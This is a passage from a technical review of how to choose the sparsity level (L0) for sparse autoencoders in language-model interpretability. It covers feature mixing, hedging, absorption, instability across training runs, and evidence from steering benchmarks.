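A sweep takes a lot of compute because it means training a complete SAE at every L0. A shortcut is to change L0 during a single run, and it is safer to start too high than too low. On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11. Both then trained for 5,000 steps at 11, the correct value. The first learned the correct features, but the second kept many wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the second was stuck in a local minimum, though it may also have needed more than 5,000 steps to recover.

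This schedule still requires knowing where to stop. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to automate that by adjusting L0 every 100 steps. If m is the current value of c_dec, their method estimates its slope from the last change in L0:

slope ≈ (change in m) / (change in L0)

An optimizer then moves L0 toward a lower m. The method also adjusts the slope by 10% of its size, to help L0 keep falling through the flat stretch above the correct value. The printed formula subtracts this adjustment, which would push L0 up in ordinary gradient descent, so the sign may be a misprint. The method worked very well on synthetic data, but it needed a lot of tuning on language models, because c_dec is noisy and responds slowly to a change in L0, and overshooting can damage the SAE permanently. It also replaces one setting with at least five: the starting L0, the size of the adjustment, the learning rate, and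 the smallest and largest allowed steps.

Training one SAE at a low and a high L0 together, as in the previous section, avoids the search. But one L0 must be below the true value and the other above it, so the user must already know roughly what the true value is.

JumpReLU may find the right L0 partly by itself. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11, probably because these features have a strength near 1 when present and 0 when absent. A correct firing then removes a lot of error while an unnecessary one removes almost none, so any penalty between those two amounts gives the same result. Features in a language model probably vary much more in strength, which would make the two cases harder to separate. The JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma reached L0 values far from 200, so L0 still has to be chosen.

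Two other approaches try to derive the right sparsity from a general principle. One is minimum description length, which selects the SAE that gives the shortest full description of the data, counting the bits needed to record the latent activations and to correct the remaining error. A higher L0 makes the first part longer and the second shorter, so the total can be smallest at an intermediate L0. But at any fixed L0 below the true one, description length would tend to favor mixed latents for the same reason that reconstruction error does. The method can help only if it rules out L0 values that are too low, which depends on how precisely the researcher chooses to record the activations and errors.

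Approximate feature activation instead uses the length of each input to set how many latents fire, with no fixed K. If the features are perpendicular and have length 1, the input's squared length equals the sum of the squared strengths of its features. An SAE can then keep firing latents until their squared activations account for that total. But the same equation holds for any complete set of perpendicular directions. The blends (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 satisfy it as well as f1 and f2 do, and they also get a perfect c_dec.

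Much of the recent work improves control over sparsity but doesn't show researchers what L0 to aim for. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate how many latents each input needs, but the user still sets the average. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target L0, and in *SynthSAEBench* Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the penalty automatically to reach a target. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to Top-K SAEs and picks the strength that gives the highest monosemanticity score without worsening reconstruction. That score directly measures what researchers want from latents, but when K is too low, the reconstruction condition could exclude the settings that undo the mixing.

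Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise treating c_dec as one signal among several. They expect many indicators to agree near the correct L0, and they trust their scores more for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. Someone who can train SAEs at a range of L0 values can therefore compare c_dec with probing results at more than one k, and look for the elbow in c_dec as well as the minimum. If the signals disagree, the higher candidate L0 is usually safer, especially with JumpReLU.

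## Whether the right L0 would reveal a model's real features

Anyone who treats latents as evidence about a language model needs them to match the features the model itself uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a reason to think that most latents do not. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions.
2. Some of those features appear together more often than chance would predict, and others less often.
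3. Most SAEs have an L0 below the true L0.
4. Therefore most latents are mixtures of features.

The synthetic experiments and the theorem give fairly solid support for inferring the fourth claim from the first three. The claims themselves are harder to establish for a real model.

### Features that are not single directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that features are linear. But they cite Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as points on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it.

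Circles also make the true L0 ambiguous. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, can reconstruct any day with one latent active. Three latents spaced evenly around the circle can also reconstruct any day, usually with two active, whatever angle the first one points at. So the circle adds one or two to the true L0, depending on which set of latents counts as correct.

SAEs with the wrong L0 fail even when every feature is linear, but that doesn't show that an SAE with the right L0 would handle circular features well.

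### How strongly features are correlated

The second claim is the safest. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents, then added one more and continued training. The new latent came to fire on CSS (styling code) in web pages. Among the existing latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files, lost the most of this new direction. It had apparently contained part of the CSS concept, which often appears alongside its own.

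Negative correlations are probably much weaker in language models than in the synthetic data. If two features each appear on a fraction p of tokens, their correlation can be no lower than −p/(1 − p), which it reaches when they never appear together. In the five-feature experiment p was 0.4, so the limit was −0.67. Latents in SAEs trained on language models fire far less often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-2 SAE latents that reappeared reliably across training runs fired on about 0.4% of tokens. For two features that rare, the limit is about −0.004.

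A "French poetry" latent is therefore unlikely to contain a noticeable negative piece of "Harry Potter". It could contain thousands of tiny negative pieces of other features, which would look like noise. Positive correlations have no such limit, because two rare features can always appear together.

### The best L0 depends on width

The third claim compares an SAE's L0 with the number of features active in the model, but an SAE may be too small to hold all of those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. These SAEs should learn the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The latents were cleanest and c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, so the full data's true L0 of 11 would have been too high for SAEs of this size.

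Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained pieces of the 25 features that had no latent of their own. This is feature hedging, which Chanin and colleagues described before *Sparse but Wrong*. An SAE that has no latent for a feature can still reconstruct part of it by adding some of it to the latent of a correlated feature.

For example, suppose an SAE has a single latent and no biases. Feature 1 appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 10%. A latent that points at feature 1 leaves an average error of 0.10. Tilting it to include about 0.3 parts of feature 2 for each part of feature 1 lowers the error to 0.07. Penalizing firings does not discourage the tilt, because feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the tilted latent fires no more often than before.

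Mixing from a low L0 has the same cause as hedging. An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by recovering part of a feature it would otherwise leave out. In hedging, the missing feature has no latent, whereas with a low L0 it has a latent that can't fire.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and continued training. They then measured how far the old latents had moved along the new directions, and subtracted the movement expected along random ones. Hedging fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 made much less difference. This doesn't show that width matters more than L0 for mixing in general, because the test detects only the mixing that extra latents undo. If latents mix because too few are allowed to fire, adding 64 more would not necessarily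 help.

SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the models have features. The best L0 of about 200 for the SAEs with 32,768 latents is therefore, at most, an estimate of how many features are active among those an SAE of that width can hold, not of how many are active in Gemma. A wider SAE would probably need a higher L0. The third claim is more plausible if it means that most SAEs have an L0 too low for their width.

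### One average for thousands of latents

L0 is the sum of the firing rates of all the latents. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200 has an average firing rate of 0.6%. L0 can be right even if some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think they see this in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 at layer 12 of Gemma. They projected activations onto the latents' directions and plotted how often each value occurred. Mixed latents overlap with many inputs, so their projections should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the plot also had a large hump of values above 10.

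They think an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, which fits their explanation of why a high L0 harms JumpReLU less. But the plot pools all the latents, so it can't show which ones are better or worse. Part of the hump may also be ordinary firing, since 2.3% of latents fire on a typical token at an L0 of 750.

The best L0 may also depend on what the SAE is for. A higher L0 made most of the synthetic SAEs in the previous section fire less accurately but didn't harm their directions. Someone who wants to detect a concept might therefore want a lower L0 than someone who wants its direction.

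### Why the right L0 is not enough

Whatever is true of language models, the 50-feature data shows that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without recovering the true features.

An SAE with the right L0 would not necessarily recover the model's real features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso may have become more careful about this. In the September 2025 abstract, they wrote that L0 must be right to train SAEs with "correct features", but they changed this to "monosemantic features" in the ICML version. The second claim is weaker, because a monosemantic latent need not match a direction that the model uses.

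Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, gives good evidence that the right L0 is not enough to reveal a model's real features. All 16,384 of its features are linear, but about two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can appear only when a more general one does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s above and below the true value of 34, and an L0 of 25 seemed to suit most designs.

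The best F1 score at any L0 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs did not extract all of it. The comparison favors the probes because SAEs get no labels. Neither non-linear features nor a poorly chosen L0 can explain the gap, though the SAEs' width could explain part of it.

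*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs that had the correct width and L0. In the more realistic of its two data sets, where some features are much rarer than others, Top-K recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those features were among the most frequent. Width can't explain these failures, and neither can correlations between features, because the features were independent.

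Features may be harder to recover from this data than from a real model's activations. It has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while *SynthSAEBench* has one for every 23, and an L0 of 200 on Gemma 2 2B corresponds to one for every 12. But even with one for every 5, Top-K found nearly all the features in the data set where they were equally frequent.

### Feature absorption

Another known failure is feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because more specific latents fire instead. The New York latent's direction already includes the general "US city" direction, so leaving the general latent off reduces the number of active latents without increasing the reconstruction error.

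Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. A narrow SAE that has no latent for New York mixes some of it into the "US city" latent, which is hedging. Absorption becomes possible when the SAE is wide enough to have both latents. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, because their inner groups of latents act as narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner groups less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, but they don't expect it to remove both problems.

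A higher L0 should reduce absorption, because the SAE is under less pressure to limit firings, but it would not guarantee the correct latents. In the two-feature example from earlier sections, the solution with one latent for feature 1 alone and another for both features together uses 0.8 firings per input, while the true L0 is 1.2. Allowing 1.2 firings would let the correct latents reach zero error too, but the loss would still not favor them. A method that penalizes each firing, such as JumpReLU, would still favor absorption.

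### Different features from different random seeds

If SAEs recover a model's real features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on several models. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any other run.

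Raising K reduced the overlap between runs, but lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean the latents are less correct. When L0 is too low, correlations in the data push every run toward similar mixtures of features, so different runs could agree on the same wrong latents.

The unstable latents may also matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 with K = 64. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

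The unstable latents also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often divide the same region differently, much as the three latents on the circle could start from any angle. They reproduced this with synthetic features confined to a few dimensions. A better L0 could prevent the ambiguity caused by allowing too many firings, but it could not determine which division a sparse autoencoder learns when several reconstruct the data equally well with the same number of firings.

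### Nearly random SAEs that pass the tests

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also raises a doubt about the evidence from language models. It compares ordinary SAEs with three altered versions. One freezes the encoder at its random starting values, and another freezes the decoder. In the third, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

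At an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, this third version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. At an L0 of 320, it scored 0.78 on a test of editing facts, while the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0s. The experiments covered L0s from 80 to 320, so a low L0 cannot explain these results.

But calling this version "random" is a little misleading. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 to a real feature, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn, and the interpretability test uses only the encoder. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

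Even so, a latent can pass these tests when most of its direction is random, so the tests are unlikely to detect the smaller impurities that a wrong L0 causes. Fixing this requires better tests, because no choice of L0 can do it. The paper presents the result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

### Whether mixing explains weak steering

Steering means changing a model's activations along a latent's direction to push its output toward a concept. On AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simple methods such as prompting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing is part of the reason. Steering with a mixed latent pushes several features at once, sometimes in combinations that never occur in training, such as a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish together. If the latent has a negative component, steering with it may push toward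 something that is not a concept.

This is plausible, but the steering studies closest to the question do not measure mixing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models at six levels of L0. At each level, they measured whether the SAEs with more interpretable latents were also better at steering. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely:

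| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

If mixing makes latents seem cleaner than they are, the two rankings should agree least at a low L0. Instead they agreed most at an L0 of 50, the only level where the correlation was clearly different from zero. This counts slightly against the suggestion. But the correlations do not measure how well the SAEs steered at each L0, and there were only 15 SAEs per level.

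*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 public SAEs with different L0s at one layer. It finds no consistent relationship between L0 and how well steering made the model safer without making it less useful.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs on different grounds, arguing in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench relied on poor labels for the latents. They instead matched latents to topics using the tags people gave Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On AxBench, SAEs then performed nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs could steer the model.

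Jørgensen and Hansen also describe the SAEs in AxBench as having a high L0, which would count against feature mixing caused by a low L0. However, they give no figure, and an L0 they consider high could still be below 200. Someone could test the suggestion directly by training SAEs that differ only in L0, finding the latent for the same concept in each, and comparing how well those latents steer.

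### Whether there is a true set of features

Some critics doubt that there is a single correct set of features to recover. Paulo and Belrose argue that researchers should treat an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They think there are many useful ways to divide that space into categories, and that each category can be divided further. They cite the finding that a second SAE, trained on the latents of a first, can split those latents into more specific parts. Leask and colleagues likewise found that an SAE's latents change with its width, and concluded that latents are not the basic units of a model.

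If this view is right, the true L0 has no single value either. An activation for "golden retriever" might contain one feature, or three if "dog" and "animal" also count.

The circular features and the nested categories support this view better than the disagreement between training runs does, because there the difficulty lies in the model's concepts and not in how the SAE learns them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which could exist whether or not there is a true set of features. SAEs also miss most of the true features in the synthetic data sets, which have a true set by construction.

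Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a more hopeful conclusion from SAEs' failures on synthetic data. They blame the design and training of SAEs, which researchers can improve, because SAEs do badly even when the true features exist and are linear. But success on synthetic data would not show whether a language model has a single set of features.

Someone who doubts that models have real features can still use part of the L0 result. If an SAE with an L0 of 200 finds labelled concepts with fewer latents than one with an L0 of 50, that is a practical reason to choose 200. But they cannot say that the latents of the SAE with an L0 of 50 are wrong because they mix the model's real features.
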